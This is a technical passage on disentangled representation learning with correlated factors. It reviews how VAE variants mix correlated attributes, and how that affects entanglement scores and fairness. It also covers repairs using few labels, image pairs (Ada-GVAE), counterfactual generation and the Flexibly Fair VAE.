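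If each factor's importances add up to 1, two factors encoded entirely in the same dimension score 1, and two spread evenly over the same two dimensions score 0.5. Factors with no connection score 0. Two factors can also be connected through a third that shares one dimension with each of them. The score is the same whichever factor is the target, so it can't show that a code is fair for predicting foot length but not for predicting height.

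The next table gives the mean scores for the correlated pairs. The last column gives the median for the other pairs.

| Variant | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Shapes3D, size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| B: dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| C: MPI3D, two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |
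| D: Shapes3D, colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| E: Shapes3D, colour and azimuth | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |

The correlated pair gets more entangled as σ falls in every variant, while the other pairs hardly change. The effect is large on Shapes3D. Even at σ = 0.4, where the penalty for disentangling would be less than a tenth of a nat, the score for size and azimuth is about three times as high as without correlation. On dSprites and MPI3D the increases are only 0.06 and 0.04.

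The size of these increases depends partly on how one measures importance. Träuble and colleagues repeated the calculation with mutual information in place of the trees. The score on dSprites then rose from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2, compared with a rise from 0.17 to 0.28 on Shapes3D and from 0.49 to 0.54 on MPI3D. In MPI3D, the two degrees of freedom of the robot arm were already much more entangled than other pairs when they varied independently, so the correlation raised the score less. Correlation raises the score in all the variants, but the ranking of the datasets changes.

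The results for individual methods are also relevant to the theory. Of the four methods in the next table, FactorVAE entangled size and azimuth the least when the two factors were independent and the most when they were strongly correlated.

| Method | No correlation | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.11 | 0.32 |

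The extra penalty on total correlation in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE helps when the true factors are independent but encourages mixing them when they are not. Each figure is a mean over only 30 models from one variant, but this reversal is expected from the argument behind Proposition 1.

### One dimension along the correlation and one across it

Träuble and colleagues also examined individual models by changing one latent dimension at a time and looking at the decoded images. At σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4 on Shapes3D, two dimensions typically changed both object size and azimuth. One dimension followed the main line of the correlation, so the object grew as the viewing angle increased. The other covered a shorter range across that line. Even the model with the highest DCI score of the 180 trained at σ = 0.2 mixed the two factors in this way. At σ = 0.7, the best model did not.

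In the example of foot length and height, these two dimensions would be overall size and relative foot length. Proposition 1 does not explain why models learn this mixture rather than one of the infinitely many others that match the data equally well. They probably do so because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent dimension. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* summarises research that credits this noise for how well variational autoencoders disentangle. The noise encourages different latent dimensions to change the image in orthogonal directions, which roughly means that their effects do not overlap.

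Suppose also that foot length and height change the image in orthogonal directions, and that a change of one standard deviation in either has an equally large effect. Three codes then compare as follows.

| Code | Independent dimensions | Orthogonal effects on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Foot length; height | No | Yes |
| Foot length; height relative to foot length | Yes | No |
| Overall size; foot length relative to height | Yes | Yes |

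The last is the only linear code with both properties, apart from changes of order and sign. When foot length and height are independent, the disentangled code also has both properties. The same preference for orthogonal effects can therefore help a model separate independent factors but lead it to mix correlated ones.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested the role of the noise in a β-VAE by replacing it with a more flexible kind that can be correlated across dimensions, while keeping the pressure for independence the same. On images with independent factors, the average DCI score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The independent prior therefore separated the factors much less well on its own than in combination with the original noise. The test does not show what the noise does when the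 factors are correlated, so the explanation of the pattern along and across the correlation remains an inference.

### Less fair predictions for the correlated pair

Träuble and colleagues plotted the mean pairwise unfairness score of the correlated factors for variants A, B and C. The score rose with correlation strength on all three datasets. The study does not tabulate the values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

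The example of foot length and height shows how mixed dimensions can produce this result. On data with a correlation of 0.8, a classifier that predicts long feet whenever overall size is above average is right about 90% of the time. That may seem good enough, although its predictions also depend on height. If everybody's height were set to one standard deviation above the mean without changing their feet, the classifier would predict long feet for 84% of people. At one standard deviation below the mean, it would do so for only 16%, even though half of the people have long feet in both cases. If foot length had its own dimension, an equally simple classifier could make no mistakes and would not respond to height.

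A more complex classifier can combine both dimensions to recover foot length more accurately. But the correlated training data contain few short people with long feet, so there is little evidence to learn from about this group, and classifying its members correctly adds little to accuracy.

Mixing could explain the higher scores, but so could a classifier that uses a cleanly separated sensitive factor as a proxy, as in the hiring example with a noisy qualification dimension. Entanglement and unfairness rose together, which is consistent with mixing but does not show how much each cause contributed.

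The discussion of fairness in the 2020 preprint of the study is more sceptical. The caption of its unfairness plots describes disentangled representations trained on correlated data as "anti-correlated with higher fairness properties", and the published version kept the wording. Taken literally, this claim goes beyond the plots, which compare models trained at different correlation strengths and show that stronger correlations go with more unfairness. They do not show that, among models trained on the same correlated data, the more disentangled ones are less fair.

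### Why overall scores miss the problem

Träuble and colleagues computed the usual disentanglement scores for all factors together and found no clear trend with correlation strength, whether they evaluated the models on correlated or uncorrelated images. In the preprint, they conclude that standard measures are "insufficient to reveal these troublesome pairwise entanglements". A developer who selected a model by its overall score could therefore choose one that mixes the target with the sensitive attribute.

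Averaging over many factors dilutes the effect of one correlated pair on the scores, just as it does for unfairness. The team therefore recomputed the scores for only the two correlated factors. DCI then followed the correlation strength, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none.

Some of the scores cannot detect this kind of mixing. The BetaVAE score uses a linear classifier, so any invertible linear mixture of the true factors, such as overall size and relative foot length, would get a perfect score.

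The Mutual Information Gap can also fail because it can be large for two factors even when both are concentrated in the same dimension. If foot length and height have a correlation of 0.8 in the data used to compute it, overall size contains 1.15 nats of information about foot length, and relative foot length contains only 0.05. The gap is equally large for height. DCI would be 0, because each dimension is equally important for both factors.

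### Later experiments with more and stronger correlations

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) retrained four of the six methods on the same three image collections. It used a stronger correlation, σ = 0.1, and correlated up to three pairs of factors at once. In another setting, it correlated one factor with all the others at σ = 0.2. The table gives median DCI scores for Shapes3D, in per cent, measured on uncorrelated test images.

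| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | FactorVAE | AnnealedVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 77.1 | 66.1 | 62.2 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 33.6 |
| One factor with all others | 38.0 | 49.9 | 31.6 | 23.0 |

With one correlated pair, the overall score changed little, and for two methods it rose slightly. This agrees with the finding that an overall score can miss a single mixed pair. With several correlated pairs, the damage was widespread enough to show in the average.

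The effect of correlating a single pair also depends on which pair is correlated. On Shapes3D, β-TCVAE's score ranged from 62.0 to 71.1 across the pairs Roth and colleagues tried. On dSprites, correlating one pair reduced β-VAE's score from 32.2 to between 9.5 and 17.9. Overall scores can therefore reveal the problem in some cases, but a good score does not rule it out. The two studies also summarise their models differently, since Roth and colleagues report results for tuned settings, while Träuble and colleagues combined all settings.

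Two further results support the explanation that the pressure for independence causes the mixing. Roth and colleagues found that increasing β in a β-VAE made the representation less disentangled when the training factors were correlated. They also trained boosted trees to predict the factors on test data with different correlations, and the predictions got worse as the training correlation became stronger or the test data became more varied.

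Methods that don't penalize dependent dimensions can do better. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, whose method instead rewards representations with parts that can be recombined into valid images, reports a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors at σ = 0.1. Each average comes from only three seeds, and the scores without correlation had a standard deviation of 0.105, so the drop could be chance. However, DCI is computed over all factors, so it could stay high even if the representation mixes the two factors in a correlated pair.

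Simon and colleagues prove that a model can recover dependent factors without labels if each factor changes the observation in a direction orthogonal to the others, every combination of values is possible, and some technical conditions hold. This does not contradict Proposition 1, because their model learns a prior with dependent dimensions and so does not have to treat the factors as independent.

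They tested the theory with 720 models on synthetic vectors generated from three, six or nine factors. Models constrained to keep the factors' effects orthogonal recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones, while unconstrained models failed in both cases. The test was favourable in one respect, because typically a quarter of the dependent data came from a uniform distribution, so even unusual combinations were fairly common. In the image experiment at σ = 0.2, the most unusual combinations are possible but almost never occur. The method also has to calculate how every latent dimension affects every part of the observation at each training step, which takes too much compute for images.

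### The limits of the evidence

Träuble and colleagues tested one kind of model on simple images with a few known factors. Each training set had one correlated pair of factors, related linearly with Gaussian noise. They argue that this captures most of the relevant effects of more general correlations, but they do not claim that the results extend to highly nonlinear ones. Roth and colleagues have since tested several correlated pairs and correlations with a reversed sign. On Shapes3D, reversing the sign for one pair barely changed β-VAE's score, which was 64.8 in one direction and 64.5 in the other.

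Correlations in data about people are usually more complicated. Sex, age, income and education may depend on each other, and some combinations may be rare in one place and common in another. The steep drop with several correlated pairs suggests that the single-pair experiments understate the difficulty. Neither study shows how much unfairness would result for a real protected attribute. That would also depend on the classifier and on how precisely the representation encodes the target.

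### Combinations missing from the training data

The models retained some distinction between the correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues gave models trained on Shapes3D images combinations of object size and azimuth that were absent from their training data, such as the smallest object at the largest angle. The encoder placed these images where the pattern of the training images would suggest. When the team changed other latent dimensions for such an image, the decoder changed the remaining factors correctly. The decoder could also generate images from latent codes outside the range of the training data. Models trained with the other two correlated pairs of Shapes3D factors behaved similarly.

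A mixed code can represent such combinations because it may still contain all the information. For example, someone whose feet are two standard deviations above the mean and whose height is two below has an average overall size. Their relative foot length is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, far outside the usual range, but overall size and relative foot length together still determine foot length and height. The model only has to extend the pattern it has learned.

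This evidence comes from visual inspection of the models with the highest DCI scores, so it shows that good generalisation is possible, but not how common it is. Roth and colleagues also cite work by Milton Montero and colleagues that casts doubt on whether disentangled models can recombine factors in new ways. Even if the model encodes an unusual person sensibly, the prediction may still be unfair, because the downstream classifier may have learned only from ordinary cases. But if the representation still contains both factors, it may not need retraining, since a small number of labelled examples may be enough to find the directions in which the factors vary separately.

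## Separating correlated factors with a few labels or paired examples

Träuble and colleagues tested two ways of separating correlated factors. The first corrects a trained model with a small set of labelled images, and the second trains a new model on pairs of images that differ in one factor.

### Correcting a finished model

The correction requires labels for the two correlated factors only. It has three steps:

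1. Train boosted trees to predict the factors from the latent dimensions, and use the importances to pick the two dimensions that carry the correlated factors.
2. With the same labels, fit a function that predicts both factors from these two dimensions.
3. Replace the two dimensions with the function's predictions and leave the others unchanged.

The simplest choice for the function is a linear regression. Suppose foot length and height have a correlation of 0.8, and a model has stored them as overall size and relative foot length, each scaled to a variance of 1. The regression then has to find

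foot length = 0.95 × overall size + 0.32 × relative foot length

height = 0.95 × overall size − 0.32 × relative foot length

The correction has to estimate only these four weights and the two intercepts, so it needs few labels. The next table shows the pairwise entanglement score of object size and azimuth on Shapes3D after this correction, averaged over 180 models for each correlation strength.

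| Correlation strength | No labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Models trained without correlation score 0.08. At σ = 0.2, a hundred labels therefore remove about 70% of the extra entanglement, although they are less than 0.02% of the labels in Shapes3D. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 makes no difference, so the remaining entanglement is not due to a shortage of labels.

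Linear regression fails if the model has spread the correlated factors over more than two dimensions, or has mixed them with other factors. It also fails for factors without a natural order, such as colour. Regression treats the numbers assigned to colours as amounts, so for an image that could show colour 2 or colour 6, it may predict colour 4, which looks like neither. Even for ordered factors, the relationship may be curved, especially for unusual combinations.

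For these cases, Träuble and colleagues replaced the regression with a neural network classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units. They used 1,000 labels and models trained at σ = 0.2.

| Correlated pair on Shapes3D | Before | After | Other pairs, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and azimuth | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Object colour and object size | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
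| Object colour and azimuth | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.11 |

The network reduces entanglement for all three pairs, including those with colour. But for size and azimuth it does much worse than the regression with the same number of labels, probably because it has far more parameters to estimate. It still receives only two latent dimensions, so it cannot recover information that the model has stored in a third.

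The choice of labelled images matters too. For the neural network, Träuble and colleagues drew them from a distribution in which all factors were independent. To see why this helps, suppose half of the variance of the dimension for relative foot length is noise. A regression fitted to people from the general population then gives this dimension only half the weight it should have. If a person's height rises by one standard deviation and their feet stay the same, their estimated foot length rises by 0.25 standard deviations. If the regression is instead fitted to people whose foot length and height are independent, the estimate rises by only 0.08. However, collecting such a sample requires finding short people with long feet, who are rare.

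Träuble and colleagues report entanglement scores for this correction, but no unfairness scores. Less entanglement does not ensure fairness, because a classifier can still use the sensitive factor as a proxy for the target, and the correction gives it an explicit estimate of that factor. One could delete this estimate before training the classifier, and a simple test would be to compare unfairness with and without it.

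The correction also requires some labels for the sensitive factor, which disentangling was meant to make unnecessary. Still, asking a hundred volunteers for their ethnicity is much easier than collecting it for everyone in a dataset.

### Training on pairs with Ada-GVAE

The second repair uses weak supervision. Each training example is a pair of images that share most of their factors, and no label indicates which factors differ. The algorithm, Ada-GVAE (adaptive group VAE), comes from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. For each pair, it does the following:

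1. It encodes both images, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every latent dimension of each image.
2. For each dimension, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two images' distributions.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence, and treats the dimensions below it as shared.
4. It averages the two means and the two variances of each shared dimension, and uses the result for both images. The other dimensions keep their separate values.
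5. It decodes both images and updates the networks with the usual β-VAE objective, added up over the pair.

This invented example has three dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The divergence is therefore the squared difference between the means, divided by 0.08.

| Latent dimension | Means of the two images | Divergence | Means after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
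| z₂ | −1.20 / −0.40 | 8.00 | −1.20 / −0.40 |
| z₃ | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The threshold is 4.01, so only z₂ counts as changed. The decoder has to explain every difference between the two images with z₂ alone.

This makes reconstruction worse for codes that mix factors. Suppose two images show people of the same height whose feet differ by one standard deviation. In the code with overall size and relative foot length, overall size differs by 0.53 and relative foot length by 1.58. If both dimensions are equally noisy, the divergence is nine times as large for relative foot length, so the algorithm treats overall size as shared and averages it. The decoder then draws one person's feet and height a quarter of a standard deviation too large, and the other's a quarter too small. If foot length had its own dimension, averaging the rest would cause no error. This advantage in reconstruction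 can outweigh the loss in likelihood from treating correlated factors as independent.

The theory behind the algorithm does not cover this case. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves that pairs can determine the factors, up to their order and scale, but the theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that the number of changes per pair is known. It also requires that two different pairs can have exactly one factor that is unchanged in both. Shapes3D has six factors, so if only one changes per pair, at least four are unchanged in both.

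In practice, the algorithm did better when fewer factors changed, so it can succeed outside the theorem's conditions. It also usually worked best with β at 1, whereas unsupervised models often use much larger values. The smaller β is encouraging for correlated data, where a larger β tends to increase the mixing.

### Results on correlated pairs

Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE on pairs of images from the three correlated versions of Shapes3D. The images in each pair differed in exactly one randomly chosen factor. The researchers created the pairs in three ways, which differ in what happens when that factor is one of the two correlated ones.

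| Source of the pairs | New value of a correlated factor | Correlated pairs tested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Drawn from the values that usually occur with the other factor | All three | 360 |
| Intervention, common cause | Any value, all equally likely | All three | 720 |
| Intervention, direct cause | Any value for the cause, only the usual values for the effect | Size and azimuth | 300 |

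The first way is the strictest test, because the pairs also follow the correlation and so give the model no combinations beyond those in the correlated data. If object size changes while azimuth stays the same, both sizes are typical of that azimuth, and at σ = 0.2 they are usually close together.

The other two ways assume that someone can intervene on the factors, and they account for 1,020 more models. If the two factors only share a common cause, intervening on one doesn't change the other, so any combination of their values can occur. But four of the six factors in Shapes3D are uncorrelated, so both images still follow the correlation in about two thirds of the pairs.

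When one factor directly causes another, only changing the cause while holding the effect fixed can break the correlation. For a child of a given age, height can take only values normal for that age, but Träuble and colleagues let age take any value when height is fixed. This part of the study also included an even stronger correlation, σ = 0.1.

The 360 models trained on purely correlated pairs were much more disentangled than the unsupervised ones. Many reached a perfect DCI score regardless of correlation strength. A perfect score, unlike a good one, means that the representation does not mix the two correlated factors. For size and azimuth, the pairwise unfairness score dropped sharply at every correlation strength and was sometimes zero. The 1,020 models trained with interventions showed the same improvement in disentanglement, but the study does not report their unfairness.

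Small differences between otherwise identical images were therefore enough to separate the factors without breaking the correlation. This is the best evidence that disentangling can produce fair predictions from correlated data, in the sense that predictions do not change when only the sensitive factor changes.

However, the conditions were very favourable, because all the models used Shapes3D, where the renderer can change one factor while keeping the other five exactly the same. In real photographs, the effect of a small difference in foot length could be lost among changes in posture and lighting. Rendered images also show the target clearly, so a classifier has little need for a proxy.

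### Which pairs a fair prediction needs

Nobody can photograph the same person with another sex or ethnicity. Träuble and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may be impossible to intervene on such attributes. Pairs in which only the target changes are often easier to find, but they are not enough. Consider the code

z₁ = height,  z₂ = (foot length − 0.8 × height)/0.6

Two images that differ only in foot length differ only in z₂, so Ada-GVAE's objective does not rule out this code. The code's dimensions are also independent when the correlation is 0.8. But z₂ falls as height rises, so a simple classifier that predicts long feet from z₂ alone would do so more often for short people.

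Pairs in which only height differs would rule out this code, because both of its dimensions would change. They would still allow the reverse code, but its pure dimension for foot length is enough for a fair prediction. The most useful pairs therefore differ in the sensitive factor and have the same target, but nobody can photograph such pairs when the sensitive factor is sex or ethnicity.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a more general result of this kind. They divide the factors into content, which both images of a pair always share, and style, which can change. The factors may depend on each other, and content may influence style, but not the reverse. Under some technical conditions, a model can recover the content as a block that does not respond to style. The theorem does not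 separate the factors within the block, and it does not guarantee that the rest of the representation is free of content.

### Repeated images and grouped data

Repeated photographs of the same adult are easy to collect, but sex, ethnicity and face shape are all content in such pairs, so the pairs don't help separate face shape from sex when face shape is the target. They do help if the target is smiling, which changes between photographs and can therefore be distinguished from the stable features. Even then, the dimensions for smiling may contain traces of sex, just as z₂ contains traces of height.

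Age is an exception among protected attributes because photographs taken years apart show the same person at different ages. However, hair, skin, weight and the camera may also have changed. Specifying that age is the factor that changed might not solve this. In the experiments of *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, the older GVAE algorithm, which is given the factor that changed, got worse when other factors also differed.

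Another option is to pair different people who belong to the same group. Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, divide the representation into a sensitive and a non-sensitive block. Some training pairs share the sensitive attributes and others share the non-sensitive ones, and a penalty makes the two images' representations similar in the block that corresponds to the shared attributes. The downstream classifier receives only the non-sensitive block. The method doesn't need two images of the same person, but forming the pairs requires group labels for the whole dataset, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

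Their fairness results cannot show whether the method removes unfairness caused by a correlation. On a version of dSprites with shape and horizontal position correlated at σ = 0.2, their method predicted position with 99.2% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 0.002 between shapes. An ordinary neural network had the same gap and nearly the same accuracy. Predictions this accurate can have such a small gap only if shape and position are almost independent in the test data.

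The reported improvement on the CelebA photographs is not reliable evidence, because the baseline figures are probably wrong or use another measure. Ordinary networks that predicted baldness reportedly had gaps of 0.95 to 0.99 between men and women, compared with 0.01 for the new method. A gap of 0.99 would mean that a classifier labelled almost everyone in one group as bald and almost nobody in the other. Such a classifier could not reach the reported accuracy of about 98%, because most men in the photographs are not bald.

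Grouped training can also fail without an obvious warning. In *Weakly-Supervised Group Disentanglement Using Total Correlation*, Tran, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (2021) examined a GVAE that should have stored object colour, size and type in one block of dimensions, and floor colour, wall colour and azimuth in another. The first block contained only a little information about object type, while the second contained most of the information about all six factors. If the first block had been meant for sensitive attributes, discarding it would have removed almost none of the information about them. The model still had a Mutual Information Gap of 0.55, because that score does not depend on which block encodes a factor.

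### Generated counterfactuals

Image generators can make the missing pairs by editing a photograph so that the person appears to have another sex. The edit should change nothing else if the pairs are used for training, so the generator has to separate sex from the features that correlate with it, which is the problem the pairs were meant to solve.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that editing one attribute can change others in diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. The usual method strengthens an edit by increasing the influence of all the listed attributes at once. As a result, editing sex in photographs of faces also changed how much people smiled, and adding a smile made people look older and sometimes gave them glasses.

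Editing sex in chest X-rays with the usual method made it 10.7 points easier for a classifier to recognise attributes that should have stayed the same. With two other methods, the increase was 9.0 and 5.7 points. Giving separate weights to the attributes that should change and those that should not reduced it to 0.6 points, but this protects only attributes that somebody has listed in advance.

Some generators preserve correlations on purpose. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that edits images to show users what would have changed a classifier's decision. The edited images must be plausible, meaning that they don't look like outliers in the training data, and the method respects correlations between features. This is sensible for explanations, but separating correlated factors may require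 the unusual combinations of features that such a generator avoids.

Checking the generated images can remove the worst pairs. *CounterFace* (2024) uses automatic checks for visual artefacts and for the attributes of synthetic faces. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), Jung, Yu and colleagues edited the apparent sex of faces from CelebA and another collection, LFW, and kept a pair if at least three of five human annotators judged it correct. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW passed. The generator tended to remove make-up when it made women look like men, so the annotators had to accept changes in make-up even though it is not a sex characteristic.

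Jung and colleagues then used unfiltered generated pairs to train classifiers to give the same answer for both images in a pair. The table shows the results for predicting blond hair on CelebA. The last classifier is trained to match an ordinary classifier's average response to the two images.

| Training | Accuracy | Predictions that change when sex is edited | Predictions that change when hair length is edited | Equalized odds gap |
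|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Same answer for both images | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Imitation of averaged responses | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The second classifier responded much less to edits of sex, but the gap between men and women with the same true hair colour grew. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex but stays the same in the edited images. When the classifier could no longer use the edited features, it relied more on hair length. The third classifier depended less on both the edited features and hair length. It had a much smaller gap, but its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower.

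These experiments trained classifiers directly, without a disentangled representation, and measured equalized odds instead of demographic parity. But the same difficulty would affect Ada-GVAE, because both images in a generated pair show the same hair length. The pairs would therefore give the algorithm no signal for separating hair length from the target. Predictions could then stay the same when somebody edits a person's sex in an image, but still differ between men and women because of their hair.

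## Methods that use sensitive labels or allow for correlation

Ada-GVAE separates correlated factors by learning from pairs, without labels. Other methods use labels for the sensitive factor throughout training, or relax the requirement that latent dimensions be independent. When y and s are correlated, each contains some information about the other. A method can remove this shared information from the part of the code that the downstream classifier receives, which allows observational parity but reduces accuracy. If it keeps the information, predictions may satisfy interventional parity but will still reflect different base rates.

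### Flexibly Fair VAE

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, propose a variational autoencoder whose code has two parts. One part, b, has a dimension bⱼ for each sensitive attribute sⱼ. The other part, z, describes everything else. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z, b) + α log p(s | b)] − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) Πⱼ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

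The four terms have different purposes:

1. The first rewards accurate reconstruction of the image from z and b.
2. The second, with weight α, rewards each bⱼ for predicting its own attribute. The model converts bⱼ directly into a probability, so no other dimension can help with the prediction.
3. The third, with weight γ, penalises dependence between z and the sensitive dimensions, and among the sensitive dimensions themselves. As in FactorVAE, a second network estimates it by trying to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones.
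4. The fourth is the usual penalty for codes that are far from the prior.

The dimensions within z may depend on each other, because nobody needs to remove them one at a time.

After training, a user chooses the attribute that predictions should not depend on, deletes that attribute's dimension or replaces it with noise, and trains a classifier on the rest. To protect a combination of attributes, such as race and sex, the user deletes both dimensions. The same encoder can therefore serve several targets and sensitive attributes. The encoder computes b from the image, so it needs sensitive labels only during training.

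If each bⱼ recorded its attribute exactly and the independence penalty were zero, deleting bⱼ would leave a code independent of sⱼ. Any classifier trained on this code would satisfy observational parity, but in the hiring example the base-rate bound would limit its accuracy to 70%.

### Why prediction and independence conflict

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that two independent parts of a code cannot both contain complete information about two correlated attributes. The reason is that quantities computed from two parts of a code cannot share more information than the parts themselves do. If b₁ determines s₁ and b₂ determines s₂, then

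I(b₁; b₂) ≥ I(s₁; s₂) > 0.

The same applies to z and b if z determines the target. In the hiring example, qualification and group share 0.19 nats of information, so a code that recorded both exactly in separate parts would incur an independence penalty of at least 0.19γ. The penalty can fall below this only if at least one part becomes less informative. A larger α favours accurate sensitive dimensions, and a larger γ favours independence.

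Creager and colleagues tested their model on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. They deleted the dimension for shape and trained one classifier to predict shape from the remaining code and, for comparison, another to predict it from the true values of the other factors, which are informative about shape only because of the correlation. Predicting shape was harder from the remaining code than from the true factors, especially when α was large. If the remaining code had preserved horizontal position completely, a good classifier could have done equally well with it. The model had therefore probably discarded some information about position to make the code independent of shape.

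### Results of the Flexibly Fair VAE

In the main experiment on dSprites, Creager and colleagues reduced each factor to two values and trained the encoder with labels for shape and size. A downstream classifier then predicted whether the shape was on the left or the right. They compared their model with β-VAE, FactorVAE and a version of their model without the independence term. For the two unsupervised models, they deleted the latent dimension most correlated with the sensitive attribute.

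When size was the sensitive attribute, all the models achieved high accuracy and a small demographic parity gap, because size and position were independent. When shape was the sensitive attribute, the Flexibly Fair VAE removed almost the entire gap with little loss of accuracy, while none of the alternatives reduced the gap by more than about 0.05. Combining labels with the independence penalty was therefore much more effective than using either alone.

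The small loss of accuracy is consistent with the base-rate bound. The paper gives the probability of each combination of shape and position as proportional to i/3 + (k/32)³, where i and k are their respective indices. If both indices start at zero, 92% of squares and 61% of other shapes are on the right. (The correlation is then negative, not positive as the paper says, but its sign does not matter for demographic parity.) Squares make up only 14% of the images, so a classifier could equalise the rates by misclassifying about a third of the squares, which would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

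The results on real data were less clear. The task was to predict violent crime in Communities and Crime, a dataset of 120 statistics for each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who do not speak English well. These attributes are correlated with each other, so their dimensions cannot all be accurate and independent. The Flexibly Fair VAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was not better for every combination of attributes.

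On CelebA, the classifier predicted heavy make-up, and the sensitive attributes were being male, wearing glasses and being labelled "chubby". Creager and colleagues compared their Flexibly Fair VAE with β-VAE on 15 groups and combinations of groups, and neither was consistently better. The Flexibly Fair VAE was more accurate at every level of unfairness for men without glasses, but it produced no solution with low unfairness for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses.

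On CelebA, classifiers trained on the encoder's means were more accurate but much less fair than those trained on the noisy codes. The independence penalty acts on the noisy codes, so the means may retain dependence that the noise hides. The common practice of using the means as the representation could therefore lose much of the fairness benefit.

### Independence from an estimated attribute

The penalty makes z independent of bⱼ, the encoder's estimate of the sensitive attribute. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that independence from an estimated attribute does not imply independence from the true one. They think the result may be folklore, but they could not find an earlier proof.

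Their counterexample can describe two equally large groups, A and B, who take a test scored from 0 to 1. Scores are evenly distributed within each range in the table. Guessing the more likely group from each person's score gives the right answer for 90% of people.

| Test score | Share of group A | Share of group B | Guessed group | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | A | 0.3 to 0.8 |
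| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | B | 0.3 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | B | 0.55 to 0.8 |

The adjustment adds 0.3 to the scores of people in guessed group A and subtracts 0.2 from those in guessed group B. Adjusted scores are then evenly distributed between 0.3 and 0.8 in both guessed groups, so they are independent of the guess. But 40% of real group A and 60% of real group B have an adjusted score below 0.55. An audit that used the guesses would find perfect parity and miss the gap of 20 percentage points between the real groups.

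Taking a rule that is fair for the true groups and applying it to guessed groups does not help either. In a second example by Generali Lince and colleagues, the rule then gives a prediction in the top range to 25% of one group and 50% of the other. In their experiment on the Communities and Crime dataset, correcting predictions with guessed groups gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an existing method that does not use guessed groups.

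The problem in the first example comes from turning probabilities into guesses. People with scores above 0.75 have a one-in-three chance of belonging to group A, but the guesser treats them all as members of B. If a prediction is instead independent of the exact probability of belonging to A, demographic parity holds, because the share of A among people with a given prediction is the average of their probabilities, which is the same for every prediction. The Flexibly Fair VAE uses continuous estimates, so it would avoid the problem if they corresponded to exact probabilities. Trained networks rarely estimate probabilities that well, so a fairness test still needs true labels.

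### Independence given the attributes

Funke and colleagues propose a different condition, based on conditional mutual information:

I(a; b | c) = E[KL(p(a, b | c) ‖ p(a | c) p(b | c))]

where the mean is over the values of c. It measures how much a and b still reveal about each other when c is known. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person, but much of this relationship disappears among countries that are equally rich.

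One method that allows for correlation stores two attributes, s₁ and s₂, in parts z₁ and z₂ of the representation, and requires I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0. The two parts may be correlated across the population if the correlation comes entirely from the attributes, so shared information can remain in both.

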